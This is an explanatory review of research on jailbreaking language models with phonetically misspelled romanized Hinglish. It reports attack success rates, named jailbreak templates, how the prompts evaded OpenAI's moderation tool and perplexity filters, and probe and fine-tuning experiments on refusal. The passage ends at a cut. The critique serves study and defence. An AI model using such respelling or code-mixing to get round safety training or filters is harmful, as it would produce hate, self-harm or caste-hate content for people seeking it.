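# Jailbreaking language models with phonetically misspelled Hinglish prompts

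## How often the misspelled prompts succeeded

Hinglish is a mixture of Hindi and English, often romanized, meaning that people write it in the Latin alphabet instead of Hindi's own script. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested whether romanized Hinglish could serve as a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. (Safety training follows the main training on large amounts of text and teaches a model to turn down harmful requests.) They first titled their paper *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, and its latest version is called *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*.

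They sent 460 harmful requests to four small text models from 2024. Each request came in English, in code-mixed Hinglish with ordinary spelling, and in Hinglish with the sensitive words misspelled by sound, such as "haet" for "hate". Misspelling made the largest difference on the two models that best resisted the English requests. The table shows the results for requests sent without a jailbreak template, a reusable block of instructions placed around a request to weaken refusal. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, the share of responses that a judge model marked as harmful. The number in parentheses is the relevance rate, the share of non-refusals that addressed the original request.

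| Model | English | Code-mixed | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.10 (1.00) | 0.25 (0.99) | 0.50 (0.99) |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 0.06 (0.99) | 0.34 (0.98) | 0.63 (0.95) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B (Google) | 0.24 (0.98) | 0.65 (0.89) | 0.55 (0.65) |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 0.68 (0.99) | 0.74 (0.94) | 0.68 (0.74) |

GPT-4o-mini complied with one in ten English requests and half of the misspelled Hinglish ones. Code-mixing raised the rate by 15 percentage points, and misspelling raised it by another 25. On Llama, the two steps added about the same amount (28 and 29 points). Relevance hardly changed on either model, so when the models answered, they nearly always answered the question in the prompt despite the misspellings.

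On Gemma, by contrast, code-mixing alone raised the success rate from 0.24 to 0.65. Misspelling then lowered it by 0.10, and a third of the answers strayed from the request. Aswal and Jaiswal write that success rises from English to misspelled prompts on all four models, but Mistral's rate was 0.68 for both. Its answers were also more relevant in English, so an attacker would have done better to use plain English with Mistral.

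The figures for GPT-4o-mini and Llama are statistically solid. Aswal and Jaiswal computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recalculates each average over many random resamples of the data. The intervals are 0.068 wide on average, or roughly 0.03 on either side of the figure, and for these two models they do not overlap at any of the key steps. Gemma's fall of 0.10 is also larger than chance would likely explain, given intervals of that width. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, is 1.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.80 for Llama; 0.8 is conventionally considered large. However, both values compare English with misspelled Hinglish, so they include the gain from code-mixing.

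Aswal and Jaiswal ran each prompt at six temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Success varied much more between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.370) than between temperatures (0.136), so the content of the request mattered more than randomness in sampling. They report 41,400 text responses and 660 image responses for the whole evaluation, but those are counts for a single model. The factors they list beside these totals multiply to 165,600 text responses and 1,980 image responses.

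Aswal and Jaiswal also checked whether the same prompts succeeded on all four models, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.166 for the English set, 0.349 for the code-mixed set and 0.446 for the misspelled set. They take the rise as a sign of a structural weakness that different models share. A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that GPT-4o-mini and Llama refused nearly everything in English, which left few differences between prompts to rank.

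### What templates changed

Misspelling produced no significant gains once a template was added. Aswal and Jaiswal repeated the experiment with four templates, called Opposite Mode, AntiLM, AIM and Sandbox. Including the condition without a template, this gave 20 pairs of model and template. For each pair, they used a Wilcoxon test to compare the scores of the same prompts in two forms. Changing the prompts from English to code-mixed text raised success significantly in 9 of the 20 pairs. Adding misspellings to the code-mixed text did so in 2 of the 20, which were GPT-4o-mini and Llama without a template.

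The p-values for those two gains round to zero, so the gains would remain significant after any reasonable correction for running 40 tests. Some of the gains from code-mixing are less certain, such as Llama's under AIM, with a p-value of 0.0396. For Gemma and Mistral without a template, the p-value for the misspelling step is 1, which suggests that Aswal and Jaiswal tested only for a rise and that the data are equally strong evidence of a fall.

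Jailbreak templates are meant to weaken refusal, but they mostly strengthened it on the two better-defended models. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on misspelled prompts dropped from 0.50 without a template to 0.18 under Sandbox, 0.14 under Opposite Mode, 0.04 under AIM and 0.00 under AntiLM. Llama's dropped from 0.63 to 0.21 under AIM and to 0.02 or less under the other three. The one clear exception is Llama in plain English, where AIM raised the rate from 0.06 to 0.20. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that these models have strong defenses against template attacks in particular, which fits the results. The models seem to recognize familiar templates and refuse however the request inside is spelled.

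On Gemma and Mistral, the templates had success rates of 0.79 to 0.99 across all three forms of the prompt. The English prompts already succeeded so often that there was almost no room for misspelling to raise the rate.

### The 99% in the first abstract

The paper's best-known number comes from those template results. In the abstract of the first version of *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) reported a 99% success rate and a 100% relevance rate for text "when using the phonetically perturbed code-mixed prompts". The paper's results don't include that combination of rates, and no misspelled set in them succeeded 99% of the time.

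The success rate reached 0.99 only on Gemma under Opposite Mode, with the English and code-mixed prompts. The misspelled prompts scored 0.98. English prompts without a template scored 0.24 on Gemma, so the template raised the rate and the misspelling did not. The judge marked nearly every response to the misspelled prompts as harmful, but their relevance rate was 0.27, meaning that roughly three quarters of the responses did not address the request. Someone looking for specific dangerous information would usually have received other objectionable content instead.

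The 100% comes from a different model. GPT-4o-mini had a relevance rate of 1.00 on misspelled prompts under AntiLM and AIM, where the attacks succeeded 0% and 4% of the time. Because the relevance rate leaves out refusals, it can reach 1.00 on a handful of responses, harmless ones included. (For English prompts under AntiLM the printed value is −1, the code for a refusal, presumably because GPT-4o-mini refused every time and left nothing to average.)

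The image figures in the same abstract, 78% success and 95% relevance, also come from two separate conditions, but this hardly matters because the condition with 78% success had 94% relevance. The abstract of the latest version gives no percentages. A fair headline for text would have been the GPT-4o-mini result without a template, 50% success and 99% relevance. That success rate is much lower than the one in the earlier abstract, but it is more worrying.

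### Comparison with code-switching red-teaming

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) had already mixed languages to get past refusals. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, they had GPT-4o blend up to ten languages, each in its own script, into single prompts, a method they call CSRT. Aswal and Jaiswal made CSRT prompts from their own requests and ran them on the same four models without a template. They made one set from the bare questions and another from the versions that present each question as a hypothetical scenario, as all their English and Hinglish text prompts do. Relevance rates are again in parentheses.

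| Model | CSRT, bare question | CSRT, hypothetical | Misspelled Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 (0.44) | 0.23 (0.56) | 0.50 (0.99) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 (0.24) | 0.31 (0.43) | 0.63 (0.95) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.24 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.38) | 0.55 (0.65) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.52 (0.34) | 0.68 (0.74) |

The hypothetical framing alone raised the success rate by 0.11 to 0.16, which is about a third of the gap between bare CSRT and misspelled Hinglish on three of the models and over 40% of it on Mistral. This effect is not visible in the main text results, because the English baseline there already includes the framing. The 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini in English is therefore the rate for requests that Aswal and Jaiswal had already softened, and the rate for the original questions in English is unknown.

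With the same framing, misspelled Hinglish still scored 0.16 to 0.32 higher than CSRT. Misspelling does not account for all of that lead, because ordinary code-mixed Hinglish also outscored hypothetical CSRT. The difference was small on GPT-4o-mini (0.25 versus 0.23) and Llama (0.34 versus 0.31), but large on Gemma and Mistral.

It is also doubtful that CSRT was tested fairly. Aswal and Jaiswal wrote their misspelled prompts by hand, but for CSRT they translated each request into nine languages with NLLB, an open translation model, and then had GPT-4o mix the translations. Yoo and colleagues had started from human translations. When they used language models to translate instead, the success rate fell from 43.17% to 35.27% on Mistral and from 33.63% to 31.78% on Llama. They suspect that the human translators' slang and jargon described the harmful act less directly, while the formal wording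 of machine translation was easier for a model to recognize.

The rebuilt version also looks weaker than the original in ways that this does not explain. Bare CSRT reached 0.15 on Llama, less than half of what Yoo and colleagues had measured on a different set of requests. On Mistral, hypothetical CSRT did worse than the plain English prompts it came from (0.52 against 0.68), whereas in the original experiments CSRT more than doubled Mistral's rate over English. Yoo and colleagues scored Llama as understanding 78% of their mixed prompts, while Aswal and Jaiswal found relevance of 0.24 and 0.43. The two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the rebuilt prompts were hard to read. The comparison shows that careful handwritten Hinglish beat an automated ten-language mixture, but not how the Hinglish would do against CSRT at its best.

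### External filters

A developer can also screen prompts before they reach the model. Aswal and Jaiswal tried two such filters. The first was OpenAI's moderation tool, a free classifier that flags text in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. It flagged about 61% of the harmful English prompts and 7.39% (34 of 460) of the misspelled ones.

That is a steep drop, and it is hard to say what caused it. The comparison jumps from English straight to misspelled Hinglish, so the Hindi and the spelling change at once. The version of the tool matters too, and Aswal and Jaiswal do not name the one they used. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the older classifier had limited support for languages other than English. Its replacement, released in September 2024, scored 42% better on an internal multilingual test and improved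 in 98% of the 40 languages tested. It also gained a category for advice on committing wrongdoing, which is what many of the study's prompts seek. An old classifier might have missed the prompts largely because they were in Hindi. If it was the new one, the result is more serious, since OpenAI had just made a point of fixing that weakness. (The company reported no separate score for Hindi in Latin letters.)

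The second filter works on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for a text of *t* tokens the formula is

PPL = exp( −(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) ),

so a text full of tokens that the model considered unlikely gets a high score. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed the measure as a way to catch a particular kind of attack, in which a program appends a long string of gibberish to a request. They computed it with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and so did Aswal and Jaiswal.

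The harmful misspelled prompts had an average perplexity of 419.8 under GPT-2, against 23.4 for the same requests in English. Aswal and Jaiswal also had a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini convert 460 ordinary prompts from a public instruction dataset into the same misspelled Hinglish, and the converted prompts averaged 440.2. A perplexity filter could easily separate the harmful misspelled prompts from their English versions, but a threshold low enough to stop the harmful prompts would also stop many people who write harmless prompts in that style.

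A higher threshold would instead let harmful prompts through. Alon and Kamfonas tested cutoffs of 400 and 1,000 and found the best value at about 997, at which the average misspelled prompt, harmful or not, would pass. They had already noticed that non-English tokens and misspelled English raise the perplexity of ordinary prompts. Their improved detector, which also used prompt length, missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

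The Hinglish comparison is weakened by its use of a model to produce the harmless prompts. In a related experiment, Aswal and Jaiswal saw automatic conversion garble words more than a human writer would, which may have inflated the harmless prompts' average of 440.2. Even a considerably lower average would still be far above that of ordinary English, though. The two averages also don't show how widely individual prompts vary.

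### Images

In the image experiments, Aswal and Jaiswal tested 110 prompts on three systems: GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, and Nano Banana Pro, a newer Google model based on Gemini 3 Pro. These prompts had no hypothetical framing, so those in the English column are closer to plain requests than the English prompts in the text experiments. "Base" means no jailbreak template was used, and VisLM is their own template (called VisGPT in the first version).

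| System and condition | English | Code-mixed | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Base | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, VisLM | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, Base | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, VisLM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Nano Banana Pro, Base | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Nano Banana Pro, VisLM | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

On GPT-4o-mini and Nano Banana Pro without the template, misspelling accounted for most of the rise in attack success, and code-mixing added little. Relevance stayed at 0.89 or above everywhere, so the pictures matched the requests. Unlike in the text experiments, the template helped the attack on every system. This may be because the template, VisLM, was new and the models had no training against it.

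Aswal and Jaiswal claim in the caption to their table of these results that misspelling raises success across all models and templates. That is wrong for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image without the template, where the success rate fell from 0.30 with English prompts to 0.25 with misspelled ones. The difference is five or six images out of 110, too few to show that misspelling lowers the success rate.

The Gemini model itself refused 34 prompts in English, 27 in code-mixed Hinglish and 23 in misspelled Hinglish, so misspelling weakened its refusals much as it did for GPT-4o-mini and Llama on text. Google's external filter, which Aswal and Jaiswal describe as checking the model's outputs, made up the difference by blocking 39 prompts in English, 58 code-mixed and 53 misspelled. VisLM cut the model's refusals to single digits, but the filter still blocked between 51 and 57 prompts. The filter may have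 held up much better than OpenAI's moderation tool did on the prompts because it checks the finished image, not the spelling of the request.

The image results are less certain than the text results. They come from fewer prompts, with no repeated runs at different temperatures, and in the first version of the paper Aswal and Jaiswal say they could use GPT-4o-mini's image generation only through the ChatGPT website. Each type of harm has about 20 prompts, so a single image changes its score by about 0.05.

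Some of the differences between categories are still large. Without the template, misspelling raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 0.15 to 0.85 for self-harm and from 0.10 to 0.75 for religious hate. For caste hate, the rate rose only from 0.10 to 0.30, and VisLM did not help (0.25). Misspelled caste-hate prompts without the template scored 0.15 on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and 0.45 on Nano Banana Pro, the latter's lowest score in any category. Low scores may mean that the models guard well against caste hate, but they could also mean that the model drew something harmless or that the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, failed to recognize caste hatred in a picture. Aswal and Jaiswal checked the judge against human annotators only on text responses.

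## Why the models understood the words but did not refuse

Llama-3-8B gave harmful, on-topic answers to most of the misspelled requests. It could evidently read "haet" as "hate", but the word no longer made it refuse. Aswal and Jaiswal blame the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before a model reads it. They argue that misspelling breaks a sensitive word into harmless-looking fragments, and that the model still works out the meaning but doesn't refuse because its safety training covered only standard spellings. They ran three experiments on Llama to support this, but the results are better evidence of where in the model refusal fails than of why.

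It is not very surprising that the model understood the words. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks with the text unchanged but split randomly into smaller tokens than usual. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% of its performance, and 79.4% when every character was a separate token. The experiments suggest that models treat such text as misspelled but still understand it.

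The performance loss is larger outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar test in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, and the same Llama model lost about 24% of its performance on average. Misspelled Hinglish probably makes Llama somewhat less accurate too, but the relevance rate wouldn't show it, because an answer can be on topic and still contain mistakes.

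### Which words drove the refusals

The first experiment used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each token contributed to a chosen output. The output here was a refusal, typically one starting with "I cannot provide". The method starts from a neutral input and moves toward the real prompt in small steps. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in each token's numerical representation would change the model's tendency to produce the refusal. The attribution score of token *i* sums these sensitivities over the whole path:

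score(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x*′ + *a*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*a*

Here *x* is the prompt, *x*′ is the neutral input, *a* runs from 0 to 1 along the path, and F is the model's score for the refusal. A token with a high positive score pushed the model toward refusing.

Aswal and Jaiswal computed the scores at the embedding layer, where each token first becomes a list of numbers, and at layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 32. Their worked example is a request about using drama to spread hatred. In English, "hate", "speech" and "discrimination" had high scores up to layer 8, and "hate" and "speech" still had high scores at layer 16. The code-mixed version, which leaves those words in English, showed a similar pattern. In the misspelled version, the tokenizer split "haet" into "ha" and "et", and the scores of the sensitive words dropped. Aswal and Jaiswal report similar patterns for other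 prompts.

However, they chose prompts for this analysis that had each succeeded at most a third of the time in code-mixed form and at least half the time when misspelled. This selection makes some drop in the scores almost inevitable. By design, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the refusal score for the prompt and for the neutral input, so their total is smaller when the model is unlikely to refuse. A better comparison would be with misspelled prompts that Llama still refused. If "ha" and "et" scored low in those as well, their low scores could not explain why the other prompts succeeded.

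The plot may also exaggerate the drop because it leaves out every token that scored between −0.20 and 0.20. When a word is split into several tokens, its contribution is divided among them, so five tokens at 0.15 each would all disappear from the plot even though together they contributed 0.75. Adding up the scores of each word's tokens would have avoided this.

The example also changes more than spelling, so it isn't a clean test of misspelling. "Haet" is a misspelling, but "discrimination" became "bhedbhaav", the Hindi word for it. The tokenizer cuts that word into five pieces, but a model might also respond less strongly to it because it is Hindi. The misspelled version contains more Hindi overall, with "purpose" turned into "uddeshy" and "specific" into "vishisht". "Speech", which Aswal and Jaiswal list among the words that lost weight, has its normal spelling in all three versions, so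 fragmentation of the word itself can't be the reason. It may have mattered less because "hate" no longer stood in front of it, or because of the extra Hindi around it.

### What the probes detected

For the second experiment, Aswal and Jaiswal trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama to tell the harmful English requests from harmless ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers a layer computes for each token, as input. Aswal and Jaiswal then tested the probes, without retraining, on the misspelled versions of both sets, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

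The probes were about 99% accurate at every layer on English prompts. On misspelled prompts, their accuracy started at about 50% at the embedding layer, reached about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% from layer 24 on. Aswal and Jaiswal argue that up to layer 17 the model represents a harmful request in much the same way regardless of spelling, and that after layer 17 the features that matter for safety depend on the spelling.

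The probes may not have detected harm, though. The harmless prompts, reused from the perplexity test, came from a dataset called Dolly, so they differed from the harmful prompts in topic as well as in harm. The English probes did well even at the earliest layers, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, which suggests that vocabulary was enough to tell the two classes apart.

Wang, Wei and colleagues found this problem in similar probes, some of which also used Dolly (*False Sense of Security*, 2025). A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with an accuracy above 95% in most tests. They then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly as the harmless class still flagged 75%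 to 87% of these innocent prompts. When they asked the model itself whether prompts were safe, it classified over 99% correctly, both harmful and harmless.

Better training data helps to some extent. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on data that included harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. These probes clearly beat a classifier given only the text, but on a separate benchmark they still flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Aswal and Jaiswal's harmless prompts weren't chosen to sound harmful, so their probes were less likely to learn anything beyond topic. Their score of 0.99 in the middle layers shows that misspelling does not hide what a request is about, but it is less certain that those layers also represent the request as harmful.

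A model may register harm and still not refuse. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable signals inside a model. The role-play jailbreak DAN suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact, while the CodeAttack jailbreak suppressed both. Misspelled Hinglish may work like DAN, but Aswal and Jaiswal did not measure the two signals separately.

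Language could also explain the collapse in the later layers. If Hinglish shifts all the activations in one direction, every prompt could land on the same side of the probe's boundary. The probe would then get one class right and the other wrong, so its accuracy would be 0.5 even if the harmful and harmless prompts were still perfectly separable.

Some evidence suggests that language matters more in those layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a study of how to control a model's output language, found language-specific information mostly in layers 16 to 32 of Llama-3.1-8B. In *LinguaMap* (2026), the similarity between English prompts and their translations, including Hindi ones, was stable through the middle layers and declined in the final ones. But language information isn't confined to the later layers. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), Martins and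 Dunn could identify the language of a sentence at every layer of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. The language explanation therefore works only if the difference between English and Hinglish grows in the later layers or starts to interfere with what the probe reads.

Aswal and Jaiswal probed only the English and misspelled sets. Probing the ordinary code-mixed prompts too would have helped to settle whether misspelling caused the collapse in accuracy. If accuracy also collapsed at the same depth for those prompts, misspelling would not be the cause.

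A different internal signal does seem to carry over to Hinglish. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained probes on English or Hindi to detect hallucinations (answers that the source text does not support) in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the probes on a mixture of the two languages. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, ranged from 0.876 to 0.991, where 0.5 is chance. The probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in all six comparisons. One English-trained probe scored 0.934 at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a late layer doesn't always prevent transfer. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a shift that moved all the Hinglish examples equally would not lower it, but could lower Aswal and Jaiswal's accuracy figures.

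However, Singh's Hinglish was generated by a program that replaced some of the content words in Hindi text with English ones, so the prompts contained no romanized Hindi or misspellings. The classes were also very uneven (Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to 2,242 Hindi questions), which makes some of the scores unreliable. The study makes it more plausible that information about meaning survives language mixing, but it didn't test harmful requests or refusal.

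### Retraining the later layers

In the third experiment, Aswal and Jaiswal tried to repair the model. They kept layers 0 to 17 fixed and trained layers 18 to 32 to treat a misspelled prompt like its English version. The training minimized the sum of two equally weighted losses.

The alignment loss compares the model's activations for the two versions. For each trained layer, it averages the activations over the prompt and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the results:

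L(align) = average over layers of [1 − cos(*h*(English), *h*(misspelled))]

It is zero when both sets of activations point in the same direction.

The distillation loss compares outputs instead:

L(distill) = τ² · KL(*p*(English) ‖ *p*(misspelled))

Here *p* is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set departs from the first. The temperature τ, set to 2, evens out the probabilities so that less likely tokens count for more. The English output was a fixed target, so the output for the misspelled prompt had to move toward it.

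The researchers tested the result on 521 new misspelled prompts, which they had made to find out whether the attack could be automated. Three fine-tuned copies of Llama converted requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, first into hypothetical scenarios, then into Hinglish, and finally into misspelled Hinglish. Although the last step garbled some words, the prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the original Llama. This was below the handwritten set's 63%, but the requests were different and the model ran at a single temperature.

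| Training of layers 18 to 32 | Attack success rate | Relevance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Alignment loss only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Distillation loss only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both losses | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Distillation alone cut the success rate by more than half, with a modest drop in relevance. Adding the alignment loss made no clear difference, since a gap of 0.03 is within sampling error for 521 prompts.

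The alignment loss on its own restored the probes' accuracy in the later layers, but the attack's success rate fell by only 6 percentage points, and more than half of the non-refusals no longer addressed the request. Some of that small fall may therefore reflect garbled answers rather than refusals. If the collapse after layer 17 were what stopped the model from refusing, undoing it should have brought the refusals back. Aswal and Jaiswal acknowledge that this is a known weakness of probes, and suggest that the training may have brought the activations together in directions that the model's refusal mechanism doesn't use.

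They still regard the repair as causal evidence for their boundary, because distillation restored both the refusals and the probes' accuracy. But training a model to give the same output for two prompts could easily make its activations more alike as a side effect. They also report no comparison with training a different set of layers. The experiment shows that changes after layer 17 are enough to bring back many refusals, but not that layer 17 is special.

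Aswal and Jaiswal also do not report how the repaired model responds to harmless Hinglish. Llama refuses most harmful requests in English, so training it to copy its English outputs on those requests in effect trains it to refuse the misspelled versions, even without labels that mark refusals as correct. But a model could also lower its attack success rate by refusing everything in misspelled Hinglish, and the relevance rate would not reveal this because it leaves out refusals. Aswal and Jaiswal could have tested whether the repaired model does this with the 460 harmless misspelled prompts they already had.

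### Is tokenization the root cause?

Tokenization can weaken refusal by itself. Ghosh and Jyothi cite 2025 work by Geh and colleagues, who got harmful English requests past safety training by changing only how the text was split into tokens, not its spelling or language. Geh and colleagues searched for splits that worked, however, so their result doesn't show how much the particular split of "haet" matters.

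The same approach could test Aswal and Jaiswal's claim directly. One could spell "hate" correctly in a code-mixed prompt but feed it to Llama as two tokens. If refusals fell about as much as they do with "haet", tokenization would be a good explanation. If they hardly fell, the unfamiliar spelling would matter more.

Without that test, several of the study's own results count against calling tokenization the root cause. The repair did not change the tokenizer, so Llama received the same fragments as before. It still refused far more often, so the fragments do not force it to comply. The middle layers also separated the misspelled harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly, so useful information survived the tokenizer, even if it was only about the prompts' topic.

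Fragmented misspellings cannot explain all of the rise in the attacks' success rate against Llama, because about half of it came from ordinary code-mixing, before any words were misspelled. Misspellings might explain the rest of the rise, but the study that measured it had no misspelled English prompts to separate the effect of spelling from that of Hindi.

Aswal and Jaiswal also offer a broader explanation, a gap between pre-training and safety training. Models learn to understand informal spelling from the internet text used in pre-training, while safety training mostly uses standard text. This explanation fits the repair and middle-layer results at least as well as the tokenizer explanation does, and it also covers code-mixing. It is still an inference, since they did not examine Llama's safety training data. The two explanations are compatible, since fragmentation may be one reason why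 refusals learned from standard spellings fail to carry over. If the tokenizer is the main problem, though, developers may need to change how models take in text, whereas a gap in safety training calls for more training examples of how people actually write.

### Encoding words by sound

Before this study, researchers had tried to make Hinglish classifiers less sensitive to spelling by changing their input. Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023), in *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, used SOUNDEX, an algorithm that gives similar-sounding words the same code. It keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "hate" and "haet" both become H300.

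They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, older language models much smaller than today's chatbots. Their most successful BERT version placed each word's sound code directly after the word. They hid 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to fill them in, so that it learned to connect words with sounds. They then fine-tuned it to classify Hinglish posts by sentiment or offensiveness.

To test the classifiers, the researchers respelled the most important words with similar-sounding letters until the prediction changed or no options remained. On the sentiment task, this cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 67.87% to 37.93%, while the version with sound codes fell only from 70.36% to 62.50%. Extra training on Hinglish without the codes gave 41.16% under attack, so most of the improvement came from the sound information. The benefit was smaller for RoBERTa on offensive posts, where accuracy under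 attack was 60.04% with the codes and 57.42% with Hinglish training alone.

A similar encoding might help an external filter catch respelled words, but SOUNDEX is crude. It gives "hate" the same code as "hat", "hit" and "head", and the Hindi "yar" (friend) the same code as "year". Mamta and colleagues relied on the surrounding words to tell such cases apart. SOUNDEX also ignores digits, so it cannot match "W8" with "wait". It would not match "bhedbhaav" with its English translation, "discrimination", either, because the two words sound different.

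## What other studies of romanized and code-mixed prompts found

Hinglish prompts make models less likely to refuse even when every word has its usual spelling. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English with ten other languages and tested three small models. Each sentence followed the other language's grammar and took about 60% of its words from that language, with the rest in English. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the attack success rates for Hindi. Its general questions concern harms that most cultures recognize, such as extremism, and its local questions concern harms specific to a culture, such as caste discrimination.

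| Model | General, English | General, code-mixed | Local, English | Local, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 5.41% | 74.15% | 45.00% | 72.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.19% | 65.25% | 80.00% | 93.14% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.92% | 73.10% | 75.00% | 86.26% |

Llama's rise of 26 percentage points on the general questions is close to the 28 that Aswal and Jaiswal measured for code-mixing on the slightly older Llama-3-8B. Mistral's rise is 54 points here but was only 6 in their study, probably because their hypothetical framing had already led Mistral to answer most of the English requests.

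Banerjee and colleagues label the baseline column only "Actual" but describe it as monolingual English. Their printed English questions name a culture ("Specifically in Bengali culture"), so the baseline questions already single out a group, which may affect how readily a model refuses. Every English rate for the general questions corresponds to a whole number out of 74 (4, 29 and 14 for Hindi), but the code-mixed rates do not, so the two columns don't seem to cover the same set of responses. A jump from 5% to 74% is too large for this to explain away, but the exact sizes of the increases are doubtful.

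### Which words lost weight

Like Aswal and Jaiswal, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients. They ranked the words of a prompt by attribution score and compared a word's rank in English with the rank of its counterpart in the code-mixed version:

attribution loss = 1/rank(English) − 1/rank(code-mixed)

A word that falls from first place to fourth loses 0.75, while one that falls from tenth to twentieth loses only 0.05. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes in the rank of the few most influential words.

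Banerjee and colleagues found that words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost a lot of attribution when the English question got a harmless answer and the code-mixed version got a harmful one. Attribution ranks changed little when both answers were harmful or both were harmless. Aswal and Jaiswal's analysis lacked a control like the harmless pairs. However, Banerjee and colleagues present these results as word clouds, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

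In Aswal and Jaiswal's example, by contrast, "hate" kept its weight in code-mixed text and lost it only when misspelled. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts. Aswal and Jaiswal picked prompts that usually failed in code-mixed form, while Banerjee and colleagues highlight losses in prompts that succeeded in that form. In both studies, the sensitive words scored low in whichever version got the harmful answer.

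The two studies also measured influence on different outputs. Aswal and Jaiswal measured how strongly each token pushed the model toward a refusal, while Banerjee and colleagues measured each word's influence on whatever the model wrote. In the second study, a word's English score may therefore refer to a polite deflection and its code-mixed score to a harmful answer. Some of the difference between the two scores could come from the change in answer rather than from how the model read the word.

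Translating the sensitive words also matters. In Banerjee and colleagues' worked example, "destruction" scores 0.92 in English and its Hindi counterpart, "nuksan", scores 0.33, whereas Aswal and Jaiswal's code-mixed version left the sensitive words in English. But translation can't fully explain the lower scores, because "immigrants" stayed in English in the worked example and still fell from 0.87 to 0.41. The example's English and code-mixed versions may not even be the same question, since the third influential English word is "waste", with a score of 0.79, but the code-mixed table lists that score beside "deface".

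### Translating only some of the words

Banerjee and colleagues also translated selected words in otherwise English questions and asked the model for a code-mixed answer. To find the most toxic words, they removed each word in turn and measured how far the question's score fell on Perspective API, a tool that rates the toxicity of text. With Bengali on Mistral, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with full code-mixing, 28% with only the most toxic word translated, and 18% with the top two translated, slightly below the 20% for plain English. Translating words of low to moderate toxicity instead gave average success rates of 64% to 65% across the ten languages, compared with 72% for full code-mixing.

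They conclude that the context around toxic words does more to prevent harmful answers than the toxic words themselves. If so, disguising the sensitive words should not be enough to defeat refusal, which would weaken Aswal and Jaiswal's account. But translating a word can change its meaning, unlike misspelling "hate" as "haet". One replacement turned "psychopaths" into "pagol", which means mad, so some of the questions may have become milder.

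The high rate for the less toxic words may be due largely to the instruction to answer in mixed language. The rate stayed about as high when only a single word changed, and translating one ordinary word such as "fear" seems unlikely to more than triple Mistral's average English rate of 18%. Llama-3.1-8B, at least, doesn't mix languages in its answers by default. It fell back into English more than 98% of the time in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized code-mixed instructions in Indian languages. Testing unaltered English questions with the instruction to answer in mixed language would show how much the instruction contributes.

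### Recognizing risk in Roman Urdu

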